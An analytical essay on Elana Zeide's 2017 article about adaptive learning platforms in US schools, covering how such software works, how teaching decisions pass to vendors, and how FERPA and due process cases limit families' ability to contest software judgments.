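# Elana Zeide's "The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education"

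## What is the article about, and how do the tools it describes work?

*The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* is a nine-page article by the legal scholar Elana Zeide about what happens to public schools in the United States when software takes over part of the work of teaching. It appeared in June 2017 in the journal *Big Data*, in a special issue on the social and technical trade-offs of large-scale data analysis. Zeide's central claim is that such software moves decisions about students from educators to the companies that build it, even when the software works as its makers intend.

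Zeide writes about privacy law and student data, particularly what she calls the modern "permanent record". In 2017 she was affiliated with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Yale Law School's Information Society Project and the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. She has been an assistant professor of law at Nebraska since 2020, according to the University of Nebraska College of Law's profile *Elana Zeide*. According to a disclosure in the article, Microsoft supported her research at New York University on privacy in early massive open online courses, which are university-style courses open to anyone.

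The article is an overview that draws on published research, journalism and state laws, with no experiment or original data. Zeide focuses on public schools, though she thinks many of her points also apply to private institutions that receive public money, and quite a few of her examples come from universities. She looks at software that handles teaching, assessment and credentialing, three core jobs of a school. Credentialing means producing the grades, credits, transcripts and certificates that show colleges and employers what a student has learned. In an ordinary school, a teacher explains fractions, marks a quiz and enters a grade, and an office puts the grade on a transcript. One piece of software can do all of this from a single stream of data.

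### How an adaptive platform picks the next lesson

An adaptive platform is teaching software that uses data about a student and about earlier students to choose that student's next material. Zeide describes the process briefly. *Enhancing Teaching and Learning Through Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, a 2012 U.S. Department of Education brief on her reference list, gives a fuller account that describes each component of a typical platform.

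When a student watches a video or works a problem, the platform logs her answer, which parts of the video she played, when she logged in, and how long she paused before answering. No teacher with thirty pupils could write all this down. The platform timestamps and stores each entry, and a predictive model later combines the entries with background information from the school's records.

From the log the software builds a student profile, which at its simplest is a list of skills with a number beside each. A standard way to get the number is Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill from her run of right and wrong answers. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%, and the designers assume that a student who knows the skill still slips one time in ten, while a student who doesn't know it guesses right one time in five. After one correct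 answer the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. After a wrong answer it would drop to about 11%. (The full method also allows for the chance that the student learns something from the attempt.)

Such numbers are easy to misread, as Pelánek (2024) points out in *Adaptive Learning is Hard*. A score of 0.8 for adding fractions can sensibly mean an 80% chance that Jane knows how to add them, but for vegetable vocabulary it makes more sense to read 0.8 as knowing 80% of the words. Pelánek, a computer scientist, has spent more than a decade building these environments, including one that over 15% of Czech schools use, and his paper largely describes problems that turned out to be harder than they look.

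The skills in the profile come from a competency map, which divides a subject into separate skills against which the software measures progress. ASSISTments, a tutoring system with more than 20,000 student users in New England when the U.S. Department of Education described it, reported on 147 math skills from fourth to tenth grade. A map can also record which skills depend on others, which makes diagnosis possible. In Zeide's example, the platform traces a student's poor chemistry grade to an algebraic concept he failed to grasp the year before.

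The people who draw these maps have to decide how finely to divide skills. For example, they must decide whether 2/7 + 4/7 and 5/6 + 8/15 exercise the same skill. If they don't, Pelánek asks what the designer should do with 1/2 + 1/4, which has unlike denominators but is much easier than 5/6 + 8/15. Finer maps tend to fit the data better, but they are harder to maintain and more confusing for students to read.

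The platform then selects material for the student. Some systems follow rules that their designers wrote in advance, such as keeping a student on a concept until she has mastered it. More ambitious systems, which Zeide calls smart or intelligent tutoring, look up earlier students with similar profiles and deliver the material after which those students did best. Much of this technology was already old by 2017. According to *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), tutoring systems of the 1980s and 1990s had a map of the subject, a model of the learner and rules for what to teach next.

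### The video or the old lecture

Zeide gives one example, which she calls greatly simplified. A student needs three tries to get a practice problem right. The platform adds this to her profile, which now matches a pattern labelled ABCD. The software can show her a new video or send her back to the relevant part of earlier lectures. (Zeide mentions three options but names only these two.) It plays the video because, among earlier students with the ABCD pattern, 70% of those who watched a new video answered the next set of questions correctly, compared with 55% of those who reviewed old material.

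If the school has nothing else to go on, that is probably the right choice. But a 15-point gap between two groups is compatible with very different facts about the students in them. Even if the percentages are perfectly reliable, 100 students with this profile could divide in different ways. Perhaps 55 would succeed with either material, 15 only with the video and 30 with neither, in which case the video hurts nobody. Or perhaps 25 would succeed with either, 45 only with the video and 30 only with the review. In both cases 70 students would succeed with the video and 55 with the review, but in the second the software gives 30 students the wrong material. The school can't tell from outcomes alone which case is real, because no student takes the same step both ways.

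The percentages may not be reliable either. Suppose teachers used to give new videos mostly to students who were already doing well, and that stronger students get the next questions right 80% of the time and weaker students 40%, whatever they watch. If stronger students made up three-quarters of the video group but only three-eighths of the review group, the results would again be 70% and 55%, even though the video had no effect. Matching students by profile should guard against this, but only for differences that the platform has recorded. Pelánek reports related problems from his own systems. Students guess, cheat or quit early, and an adaptive platform's past choices shape the data that its designers later use to improve it. Collecting more data does not remove these errors, because they are systematic.

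Random assignment does deal with the problem of unlike groups. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, used it on a free online science platform that the nonprofit CK-12 Foundation runs for middle and high schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform randomly picked one of several kinds of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, or definitions of key words. The researchers then set the platform to give every student the help that had worked best for that question. In a live test covering more than 166,000 practice sessions, the learned choices beat random ones in all six courses. In biology, the share of sessions where students reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. So software can learn from earlier students how to help later ones, at least with questions that mostly test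 recall.

The same study gives reason for caution about Zeide's example, because the best help depended on what the researchers measured. On one biology question, 77% of students who read a paragraph from the lesson got the question right on their second try, compared with 69% of those who saw a particular hint, but the students who saw the hint did somewhat better over the whole session. The second difference is within the margin of error for a single question, but the researchers found the same trade-off when they compared strategies across 178 questions. A school might also want things other than correct answers to the next set of questions.

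Tailoring the help to each student also added very little to the measurable benefit on this platform. Schmucker and colleagues examined some 7,500 pieces of help and found only a handful for which taking account of the student's characteristics did significantly better than giving everyone the option that was best on average. They had a limited set of characteristics to work with, and the result might be different for questions that demand deeper understanding.

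### Informing the teacher or replacing the decision

Early-warning systems are software that predicts which students are likely to fail or drop out. One such system in Zeide's article shows teachers a red, yellow or green indicator of each student's chance of passing. Purdue University's Course Signals worked this way and also showed the lights to students. Red meant a high likelihood of failing, and the system could identify a student at risk as early as the second week of the semester, according to Purdue University's *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*. Purdue explained that an algorithm checked more than 20 data points and focused more on effort than on grades alone, looking at such things as whether the student had opened the online reading, done the practice assignments or joined the class discussion.

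A teacher who sees a red light beside a student's name still has to interpret it. The student may be lost, may have been ill, or may have read a friend's printed copy of the book. The teacher can offer help, phone home or ignore the light. Any of these is a data-informed decision, because an educator makes it after consulting software's analysis of student data. A data-driven system, in Zeide's usage, makes teaching decisions without human intervention. In the example of the video and the old lecture, the system picks the video, and the teacher may not know there was a choice to make.

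This distinction is harder to apply in a classroom. The typical platform that the U.S. Department of Education described includes an "intervention engine", through which teachers and administrators can override the software. If the platform plays the video by default, and the teacher could have stopped it but was busy with 29 other children, it is unclear whether the teacher or the software made the decision. Much the same uncertainty arises when a teacher has no time to check the reasons for the red light. Zeide's definition does not settle such cases, and she does not follow it strictly, since she sometimes applies "data-driven" to tools that only inform educators.

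### What reformers hoped to gain

The supporters Zeide names include the U.S. Department of Education, Bill and Melinda Gates, and Mark Zuckerberg. They objected to what they called the factory model of schooling, in which every child gets the same lesson at the same speed. Software that adjusts to each student would let one child move ahead while another reviewed what she had missed, and it might be cheap enough for overcrowded schools that could never hire tutors. Reformers hoped this would narrow achievement gaps between racial, ethnic and income groups and between boys and girls.

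They had some evidence from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers randomly assigned students to either an online statistics course or conventional teaching. The U.S. Department of Education reported that the online students learned more in half the time. This was only one university course, a very different setting from a struggling elementary school, but results like this make people want to try the approach more widely.

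Reformers also wanted to change what schools give credit for. A traditional credit largely records that a student attended a course and passed it. If software tracks skills continuously, a school can give credit for each skill when the student demonstrates it, and can rely less on occasional high-stakes tests. Students could concentrate on the skills they need. A detailed record of skills might also help a student from an obscure school compete with one from a famous school. The most ambitious plans would have stored these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter, so that people could collect credit for things they learned outside any classroom. Zeide notes that a credential has value only if admissions offices and employers trust whoever vouches for it.

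### Setting the usual objections aside

In 2017, public debate about these tools was mostly about whether they worked, protected privacy and treated groups of students fairly. Zeide takes all three worries seriously. Errors in large systems are hard to spot, and a school district cannot change its approach as quickly as a phone app maker can. Companies hold commercially valuable student data, and privacy law limits only some of what they and the schools may do with it. Software that learns from past data can perpetuate old inequalities.

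She then sets these problems aside and asks what would still change in an "impossibly perfect world" where the tools work as intended, companies use student data only for school purposes, and the analysis contains no hidden bias. She argues that there would still be structural shifts, meaning changes in who makes educational decisions and under what conditions. Students would be constantly monitored, companies would take over teaching decisions, and software would have a growing influence over what counts as education.

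This is a clever way to argue, because her criticism would still apply if somebody fixed the software's faults or a trial showed that students learn more with it. But the method also leaves out the benefits. A parent might gladly give up some say over lessons if their child could master algebra in half the time, and the article offers no way to tell whether that would be a bad trade.

Zeide says that most school technologies of the day presented their analysis to educators on dashboards, and that smart tutoring systems had "yet to migrate into the mainstream", though she thought they were about to. By her definitions, most of what schools used in 2017 informed teachers' decisions, and the data-driven system at the centre of her argument was still largely a forecast.

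## How do decisions about students pass from educators to vendors?

Zeide describes three structural shifts, but only the second literally transfers decisions. In that shift, teaching decisions move from educators to the vendor, the often for-profit company that supplies the school's software. The other two are related to this transfer. The first is constant monitoring, which produces the records the software needs to choose a student's next lesson. The third is the software's influence over what counts as education, which is related because the software needs some definition of success to choose between lessons.

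### Practice that stays on the record

A good teacher also assesses her students all day. She hears a wrong answer, corrects it, and has probably forgotten it by the following week. Educators call this feedback formative because it is meant to help students while they learn. Schools have traditionally kept it separate from the summative tests that judge what a student has learned, and from the transcript that goes to a college. An adaptive platform can use one log for all three. Zeide argues that merging them "raises the stakes of every mistake or misstep", since anything a student does while practising might end up in the digital equivalent of a transcript.

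The log also tends to grow, because designers generally assume that more data are better. Some of the article's examples go well beyond right and wrong answers. Exam-proctoring software uses video and facial recognition to check who is taking a test. Oral Roberts University required students to wear Fitbits. Some researchers hoped that sensors would one day track students' eyes or breathing to judge how engaged or anxious they were. Anyone who keeps such data can use a new algorithm years later to draw conclusions that nobody anticipated when the data were collected.

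Zeide expects students in these conditions to experiment less and speak less freely. She compares the forgetting that happens in an ordinary classroom to the expungement of juvenile criminal records. She says it protects a person's chance to leave the past behind, which she calls "revisability", a word she borrows from Andrew Tutt. She thinks storing student records on a blockchain would make them "truly public permanent records". That overstates the danger a little, because a blockchain can hold a code that proves a certificate is genuine without revealing the certificate or the practice problems behind it.

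The argument is weakest where it moves from recording a mistake to counting it. Under the previous section's assumptions about slips and guesses, a wrong first answer lowers the estimate of a student's mastery from 50% to 11%, but three right answers in a row then raise it to 92%, and two more raise it above 99%. If the school reports only the current estimate, her first mistake ends up having almost no effect. That is more forgiving than a teacher who averages a bad September quiz into the final grade.

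The student's wrong answer is still in the log. Whether it ever hurts her depends on policies about how long the school and the vendor keep the log, who can see it, and what they use it for. A school could have practice data deleted every summer and still use the software, provided the vendor could keep the general statistics it had already drawn from the data.

There is some reason to fear that schools themselves will choose badly. Zeide mentions a university president who tried to use predictive analytics to decide which freshmen to encourage to drop out, in order to improve the university's reported retention rate.

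Zeide's claim about how students react to monitoring needs evidence, but its citations are faulty. She writes of "documented chilling effects" on what students say, the risks they take and the range of opinions they hold, and cites references 124 and 125. In the journal's typeset version, the reference numbers in the text run to 149, but the list stops at 124, which is a paper about why analytics failed to inform an institution's strategic plan.

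The citation numbering goes wrong much earlier. An article by Ryan Baker on "stupid tutoring systems" is number 38 in the text and 34 in the list. By the time Zeide reaches chilling effects, the gap seems to have grown to 18, since the citations just before and after match entries 18 places up the list. Applying the same correction to her claim about chilling effects would lead to two posts on Larry Cuban's education blog about algorithms and automated classrooms, which are unlikely to document the effects of monitoring. The citation numbers for her related claim, that a sense of vulnerability holds students back and affects minorities most, don't seem to fit either. Both claims may be true, but readers who want to check them have to look for evidence themselves.

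### The choices that come with the software

When a school outsources a function, it also hands the vendor the decisions that function involves. The vendor of a platform that teaches fractions, for example, decides how many right answers amount to mastery, when a struggling student should get a hint, and when to move on. In an ordinary classroom, the teacher, the principal or local policymakers make these decisions, which look like technical settings in the software. Zeide argues that vendors who control them "exercise significant authority over fundamental aspects of education".

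Suppose a platform sends a boy back to last year's algebra because that has usually helped students with his profile. His teacher knows that he understood the algebra and that he has just spent a week at the hospital with his brother. The platform has no place to enter this, so its recommendation, which is based on how earlier students did, can't take it into account.

Zeide concludes that teachers lose room to act on what they know, but only "to the degree that educators and institutions defer" to the algorithm. A teacher who can overrule the platform, and does so when she sees fit, loses little except time. She loses much more if her principal wants an explanation every time she overrules it. Zeide has no figures on how many teachers are in either position, so she describes what teachers would lose through deference without showing how common it is.

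Personalized software can standardize decisions about students, even though two students on the same platform may see different material all year. The same rule picks the material for both of them, and usually for students in every other school that uses the product, whereas a thousand teachers with the same stuck student would do many different things.

The rule may also be simple. Michael Barbour, who has worked in online and distance learning for almost three decades, told the National Education Policy Center that most products marketed as personalized learning give students a quiz and then reteach the topics they missed. In the opinion piece *Six Questions We Should Be Asking About Personalized Learning*, Roy (2018) likewise objected that such programs lead students along a prescribed path. Both critics are giving their impressions, and neither description would fit the more ambitious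 tutoring systems that Zeide expected soon.

Uniformity also has merits. Zeide notes that a teacher's marks may depend on whether she grades before or after lunch, and that well-meaning teachers can be biased against some groups of students. Software doesn't have the first problem. But a mistake in a popular product's rule reaches every classroom that uses it, whereas teachers who use their own judgment make different mistakes, and some of them will notice.

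Shifting decisions to vendors also distances families from whoever makes them. A mother who wonders why her daughter is repeating a unit would normally ask the teacher. If the platform made the choice, the teacher may not know why, and the mother has to ask a company whose customer is the school. Even if she gets an explanation, it may be a set of probabilities she can't interpret. Zeide worries most about parents who already feel shut out of their children's schools. How bad this gets depends partly on the school, which parents can still visit in person and which could refuse to buy software that its own staff can't explain.

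### Software for the poor, teachers for the rich

Zeide predicts that cheap software, which reformers hoped would help overcrowded schools catch up, could instead produce a two-tier system. A well-funded school can afford teachers with the time to depart from the software's recommendations or add their own assessment to its scores, while an underserved school may have to rely almost entirely on the software. Students at both schools would get lessons that adjust to their answers, but only students at the well-funded school would have somebody who could make an exception for them.

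This is perhaps the most original part of the second shift, because the poorer school could be at a disadvantage even if both schools used the same product with the same settings. The inequality would lie in whether each school has someone able to overrule the software.

The article presents this as a risk but cites no evidence for it. It also doesn't consider what the poorer school would have without the software. If the alternative is an overworked teacher with 35 students, or a series of substitutes, there may be little individual attention to lose, and students might learn more from the software. The gap in test scores between rich and poor schools could then narrow while the gap in human judgment widened. Zeide doesn't say how she would weigh one against the other. Some poor schools might also be unable to afford the software.

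### Deciding what counts as education

Zeide contrasts education with online shopping to explain why the third shift matters. A shopping site can influence how a customer browses and perhaps which widget she buys, but it doesn't alter the widget. In education, the software helps shape the product. If it drills a student in the steps for adding fractions but never teaches her what a fraction is, she gets a different education and may not know that anything is missing.

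Much of this transfer happens through the competency map. Someone has to decide which skills go on it, what performance shows that a student has each one, and how the software will measure that performance. Zeide calls these decisions value-laden. She accepts that ordinary grading also involves interpretation, but she objects that the vendor's judgments are harder to see and end up defining education for everyone who uses the product.

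A vendor can decide a lot before any student logs in, as with the platform that chose between a new video and an old lecture. The designers decided that the software could offer only videos and lectures, so it would never suggest working through the problem with a classmate or asking the teacher. They counted a student as successful if she answered the next set of questions correctly. If they had tested her a month later, or looked at whether she chose to take more mathematics, another option might have come out ahead. (On the CK-12 science platform, the best kind of help did change with the measure.) They also decided which students to treat as alike. Two students who each needed three tries have the same pattern, even if one was guessing and the other was correcting her own mistake.

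Once these choices have been made, the platform only has to calculate which video to show. A teacher who can override the platform could reject the video, but she could question the earlier choices only if she knew about them.

Zeide expects the result to be a narrower education. Software can respond only to what it measures, and in 2017 it measured knowledge and skills much better than it did teamwork or other "soft" abilities that matter for long-term success. Schools in the United States have also tried to prepare citizens, promote social mobility and encourage intellectual fulfilment. These aims are hard to put on a competency map, and she fears they could become "an afterthought". She raises similar worries about universities in *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, including "authority shifts" and "narrowly defined goals".

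But a narrow tool doesn't necessarily narrow a student's whole education. A class might spend forty minutes a day on a mathematics platform and the rest of the day on history, music and debating the news. This risk is greater if the platform covers most subjects, or if a principal judges teachers by its scores. Federal and state policy also sets broad requirements for schools, so vendors mostly control the details within them, though those details can be what matters to a student stuck on fractions.

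The obvious remedy for software that doesn't measure teamwork or curiosity is for vendors to measure them. That would make the first shift worse, because it would mean recording how students talk to one another and what holds their attention. A school could avoid both problems by leaving some qualities unmeasured and trusting teachers to foster them.

### Haven't textbooks always done this?

Much of this could also be said of textbooks. A textbook's publisher decides the order of topics, what a fifth grader should know about fractions, and what kind of answer the exercises require. Test makers have arguably had even more influence, since schools have good reason to teach what the test covers. Roy pointed out in 2018 that two established education publishers, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt and McGraw-Hill, had also designed adaptive software. If private companies shaped schooling long before adaptive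 platforms, it is fair to ask what has changed.

In the abstract of her 2017 article, Zeide wrote that textbooks set off "public and heated debates", while schools often adopt educational technology ad hoc. The body of the article doesn't develop this contrast or compare how districts buy textbooks and technology. The contrast is plausible, since a teacher can start using a free app without asking a school board, and the board is unlikely to hear when the vendor changes how the app defines mastery.

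But if this is the main difference, much of the problem lies in how schools buy software. A district could hold public hearings on its mathematics platform and then use the same product. The vendor would still make the decisions, but with the community's consent. Zeide would probably accept this, since in her conclusion she asks for choices that are open enough for the public to examine. Sparks (2017) reported in *Just Having Data Changes How Schools Make Decisions. But Should It?* that Zeide wanted platforms to disclose information such as the research behind their benchmarks and the teaching methods behind their curriculum.

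Zeide gave a second reply in "Robot Teaching, Pedagogy, and Policy", a chapter she posted online in August 2019 and published in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020). Kronk (2019) reports in *Personalized Learning and AI in Education* that she wrote that schools had long outsourced work, but that much of it "related to ancillary services". With automated instruction, educators can delegate "the entire instructional process", including the decisions that shape curricula and standards. She thought communities should be free to do this after giving it the same scrutiny they give textbooks and standardized tests.

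*A Guide to Contracting Out School Support Services*, by Mathis and Jimerson, provides some support for Zeide's history. According to the guide's summary, as reproduced by In the Public Interest, virtually all school systems have used private vendors to some degree, and the largest and most visible efforts to privatize services have been in food, transportation and cleaning. But because the guide is about support services, it can't show how much of teaching and testing schools had already handed over.

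Zeide's reply does not answer the objection about textbooks and tests. Standardized tests are the main difficulty, because they were never a support service. Assessment is one of the three core functions on which she built her 2017 article, and outside organizations were writing and scoring tests long before adaptive platforms. She concedes the point in her comparison with "textbook and standardized test selection", since she treats both as things that schools already choose from outside. Her reply may well be right as a claim about software. Kronk quotes her as saying that most third-party software had handled organizational work and not academic work.

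Zeide could have better explained how adaptive platforms differ from textbooks. A textbook gives every student the same pages, and the teacher decides who reads which ones and when. An adaptive platform also makes that decision. School board members can read a textbook before voting on it, but nobody can review an adaptive platform that way because what it shows depends on students who haven't logged in yet, and the vendor can change it after the vote. Zeide comes close to this point when she contrasts the public way schools make policy with the "black boxes and invisible infrastructures" of personalized learning.

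That answer works less well for tests, which do produce verdicts on individual students. But the maker of a state test doesn't usually teach the class. A teacher who believes the test misjudged a student can give her a good grade, and a college that looks at both will see that they disagree. If one product teaches the student, tests her and certifies the result, the vendor uses its own definition of success both to choose her lessons and to grade her. If that definition is poor, she could still do well by it, and her record might contain no other assessment that reveals the problem.

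## Can students and parents challenge a decision made by software?

In her 2017 article, Zeide claims that when vendors take over teaching decisions, families lose agency and find it harder to hold anyone accountable. She makes no legal argument in it about due process, the fair procedure a government owes people before taking something important from them. The phrase appears only in her reference list, in the title of an article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on automated scoring. Zeide later proposed, in *Big Proctor* (2022), that students use an old federal law on school records to contest being flagged for cheating by software. By 2025, in *Student Privacy's Student Neglect*, she thought that law gave families little real help, and she wanted new procedures for challenging automated conclusions about students.

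### What purpose limitations allow

State legislators had meanwhile tried a different kind of protection, called a purpose limitation, which lets vendors use student data only for educational or school purposes. California's version bars companies from selling the data, using it for targeted advertising, or profiling students for anything except "K–12 purposes". Fifteen states had passed such laws, according to Zeide's *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations* (2017).

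California defines a K–12 purpose as roughly anything that customarily happens at the direction of a school, teacher or district, while Colorado leaves the definition to the contract between school and vendor. Either way, a purpose is educational if the school says so, and Zeide calls the resulting protection "more procedural than substantive". It stops a vendor from selling a list of struggling ninth graders to an advertiser, but it rests on the assumption that the school's own use of the list is good for those students.

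Her best counterexample is the president of Mount St. Mary's University, a private Catholic university in Maryland, who wanted to push the most at-risk freshmen to leave within their first month. Colleges generally count the freshman class in the autumn and later report what share of it returned for a second year. Suppose a college has 400 freshmen and 100 of them will leave before the second year, so that 75% return. If the president gets 25 of those 100 to leave before the count, the college can report that 300 out of 375 returned, or 80%. Its ranking may improve even though it hasn't helped any students stay.

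A tutoring office could use the same list of at-risk freshmen to decide whom to help. A purpose limitation doesn't distinguish between these uses, because both concern retention, which is a school's business. A single scandal doesn't show how often schools behave this way. The example also fits awkwardly with Zeide's worry about vendors, since the head of the institution misused the predictions.

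Zeide is similarly concerned that companies and schools test new products on students, usually without explicit consent or review by an ethics board. A purpose limitation allows this too. But not all such experiments are abuses. The random trials on the CK-12 science platform, for example, led to better help for students.

Zeide notes that many of the state laws limiting how vendors use student data expressly exempt personalized learning, and that California lets vendors use the data for adaptive services. Even without these exemptions, limits on data use would not give a parent a way to argue that the software has reached the wrong conclusion about her child.

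### FERPA, step by step

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), the main US federal law on student records, does give parents some right of challenge. Congress passed it partly because schools were keeping secret files. The Digital Futures Commission's *Lessons learned from the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* recounts a case from a magazine article of the time. A school told parents that their daughter couldn't attend her graduation ceremony because her record described her as a "bad citizen", then refused to let them see it.

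FERPA applies to schools that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools and most colleges. Parents hold the rights under it until the student turns 18 or enters college. Suppose a platform labels a seventh grader "not ready for algebra", the school puts her in a slower class, and her father thinks the label is wrong.

The father can start by asking to inspect his daughter's records, which the school must show him within 45 days. A record counts if it relates directly to the student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Zeide warns that this definition may miss data that software processes in real time and never stores in the traditional sense. That gap may be fairly small here, since adaptive platforms usually keep their logs. A bigger problem is that the rule that turned the daughter's answers into a label isn't a record about her.

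He can then ask for an explanation, because schools must respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret a record. The school can tell him what "not ready" means, but may not know why the platform applied the label to his daughter if the vendor has never explained it.

Next, he can ask the school to amend anything that is inaccurate or misleading or that violates his daughter's privacy. If the school refuses, it must offer him a hearing. The person who runs the hearing may be a school official but can't have a direct interest in the outcome, and the father may bring a lawyer at his own expense. The school must give its decision in writing. If he loses, he can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the contested part of the record and include whenever it discloses that part.

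If the school ignores these rules, he can complain to the U.S. Department of Education, but he can't sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued because his university had told the state's teacher certification agency about alleged sexual misconduct. The Supreme Court held that FERPA's limits on disclosure set conditions for federal funding and do not give individuals rights they can enforce in court. Later that year, in *Taylor v. Vermont Department of Education*, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to the right to inspect records.

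The department's main penalty is to cut off a school's federal money, which would hurt students more than most privacy violations do. According to Zeide, the department has never done this in FERPA's fifty years. She also cites a 2018 report by the department's inspector general, who found that some complaints had gone unresolved for years and that the office had no documented process for tracking them.

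### A wrong fact or a wrong judgment

The father's chances mostly depend on what he wants to correct. If the platform recorded twelve right answers as two, the record is inaccurate and he has a good case. He probably doesn't have a good case if the platform recorded every answer correctly but produced a poor assessment from them.

When people make the decisions, the Department of Education's guidance is clear that parents can use the amendment procedure to correct facts that a school recorded wrongly, but not to challenge a grade, an opinion or a substantive decision about a student. The school doesn't have to hold a hearing on such a challenge. This limit dates from December 1974, when Congress amended the new law after schools and universities objected to it. The sponsors explained that a parent could correct a grade that the school had copied wrongly, but could not use the hearing to argue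 that the teacher should have given a higher one.

Software's conclusions don't fall clearly on either side of that line. In *Big Proctor*, Zeide tested the idea on online proctoring software, which many schools adopted to detect cheating when the pandemic moved exams into students' homes. She describes misidentifications and false flags that particularly hurt students from marginalized groups. She found that they had little recourse under biometric privacy, consumer protection or antidiscrimination law, so she suggested FERPA's "overlooked rights of review, explanation, and contestation" as a stopgap. Mita argued in the *Hastings Law Journal* in 2023 that schools should pause their use of such software, and cited a news story about a student who said it had flagged her for reading a question aloud.

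How much Zeide's proposal would help a student depends on what the software put in the record. If it recorded that she left the room for two minutes, that is a factual claim that the video might disprove. If it gave her a suspicion score of 87 out of 100, the school can reply that the record is accurate because the software did produce that score. She could answer that the score is misleading because anyone who reads it will take it as evidence that she cheated. If a dean has already ruled that she cheated, the school will say that she is contesting a substantive decision.

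I think the "misleading" argument is stronger than the department's guidance suggests. The word is in the statute, and the "bad citizen" label that helped persuade Congress was not a copying error. But the guidance would support the school, and the student couldn't ask a court to overrule it.

Estimates of what a student knows are even harder to contest. The 82% estimate of mastery in the Bayesian knowledge tracing example depended partly on the designers' assumption about how often students guess right. A parent can show that the platform logged an answer wrongly, but she probably can't challenge that assumption, because it isn't a fact about her child, or the 82% itself, because it looks very much like a grade. So the right to amend covers the data that go into the software and perhaps some of its claims about events, but probably not its academic assessments, the decisions that most worried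 Zeide in 2017.

Even a parent with a good case may not get far. In her 2025 article, Zeide describes records scattered across many systems, notices full of vague legal language, and schools with no procedure for contesting what an algorithm has inferred. She also cites a legal scholar, Gamal, who found that the administrators who judge FERPA hearings are often the officials who created the record or their colleagues. The rule against judges having a direct interest in the outcome should exclude those officials, but it doesn't exclude their colleagues. These problems are worse for families without money, time or connections at the school. Zeide relies here on other legal scholarship, not on a count of how often parents win, so their chances are hard to estimate.

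### What the Constitution adds

Students at public schools also have constitutional rights, which they can enforce in court. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), public schools in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended students for up to ten days without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a school suspending a student must tell him what he is accused of and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and let him give his side. This can be a short conversation with the principal.

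The Court was much more deferential about academic decisions. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the University of Missouri had dismissed a medical student for poor clinical work. The faculty had warned her and considered the decision carefully, and the Court held that they didn't owe her a formal hearing. It reasoned that judging a student's work takes expertise and is unlike finding out whether somebody broke a rule.

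A student's rights can therefore differ depending on how a school uses the same software. If a public high school suspends a student because proctoring software flagged her, it owes her at least an explanation of the evidence. If it moves her to a slower class because a platform gave her a low score, she may not have lost anything that the Constitution protects. Even if she has, a judge is likely to defer to the school.

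Software may not deserve this deference. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court said that judges should respect an academic decision unless the people responsible did not actually exercise professional judgment. If the platform chose a student's class and the school just accepted the result, she could argue that nobody exercised that judgment. The school would answer that choosing the platform was a professional judgment, and it might well win.

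The closest case about secret scoring involved teachers in Houston, whose school district rated them partly with a statistical model from a private company, SAS. The model estimated how much each teacher had raised students' test scores. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the whole district's analysis, which could change everyone else's scores. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He said the remedy for a secret algorithm was to overturn the district's policy of relying on it, while leaving the company's trade secrets intact. The district settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

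The ruling gives students only limited encouragement. It came before any trial and doesn't bind other courts. The teachers also stood to lose their jobs, which the law protects more strongly than a place in a particular mathematics class.

The teachers sued the district rather than SAS because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts what states do, and public schools are part of the state. A private company doesn't ordinarily become part of the state by working for it. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court applied this principle even to a private school that got at least 90% of its money from public sources. But a public school can't escape its own duties by hiring a vendor. If it suspends a student because the vendor's software flagged them, the suspension is still the school's decision.

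### Teachers are hard to challenge too

Students may not have lost much, since teachers don't publish their rules for giving an essay a B, and FERPA has never let parents appeal that grade. Human judgments in school records can also do lasting damage. According to The Regulatory Review's *Fixing FERPA to Protect Marginalized Students* (2022), the law professor Najarian Peters argues that FERPA still lets school staff enter subjective comments that portray Black children negatively, which can keep them out of gifted programs.

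Software could be easier to check than a teacher's judgment. An engineer with access to a platform can often rerun a past decision with one fact changed in minutes, which nobody can do with a teacher's decision. The engineer can also test whether the platform treats two groups of students differently. However, engineers with this access usually work for the vendor.

Students never had much of a legal right to contest academic judgments, so I think the claim that software takes that right away is wrong. But they can lose the chance to settle the matter informally with a teacher. If the teacher can't change the software's decision, parents have to rely on formal rights that were always weak.

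Peters's remedy would apply equally well to both kinds of judgment. She wants schools to validate information before it goes into a record and to substantiate the reasoning behind a decision. A school that couldn't explain why a platform had labelled a child "not ready for algebra" would have to leave the label out of the record.

### Who should check the software?

In 2017 Zeide called for more transparency, accountability and caution, and for oversight that keeps up with the technology, but she gave few details. In the later *Big Proctor*, she recommends a moratorium on proctoring software until companies can show that their products are accurate and fair.

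Her 2025 article adds "technological due process", a term Danielle Citron used in 2008 for government agencies that automate their decisions. It means procedures that let a person learn of, understand and contest a decision made by software. Zeide wants students to be able to contest "unfair inferences" as well as inaccurate information, which would fill the main gap in FERPA. But she presents this as a principle and doesn't say who would hear the challenge, what would make an inference unfair, or whether the decision would stand in the meantime.

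Appeals also can't deal with most of what an adaptive platform does. If it chooses new material for each student every two minutes, it makes 600 decisions in a forty-minute lesson with thirty students, and these are too many and too minor for individual hearings. A right to contest makes sense for placement, discipline and credit, but for the small decisions, somebody needs to examine the rule that produces them.

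In 2019, the National Education Policy Center, a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, proposed that an independent public body review educational software. Its reviewers could examine the competency map, test the software for errors and bias, and keep a bad product out of thousands of classrooms, which few parents could do themselves. But reviewers wouldn't know that a student had spent the week at the hospital with his brother, so he would still need a teacher with the authority to overrule the platform.

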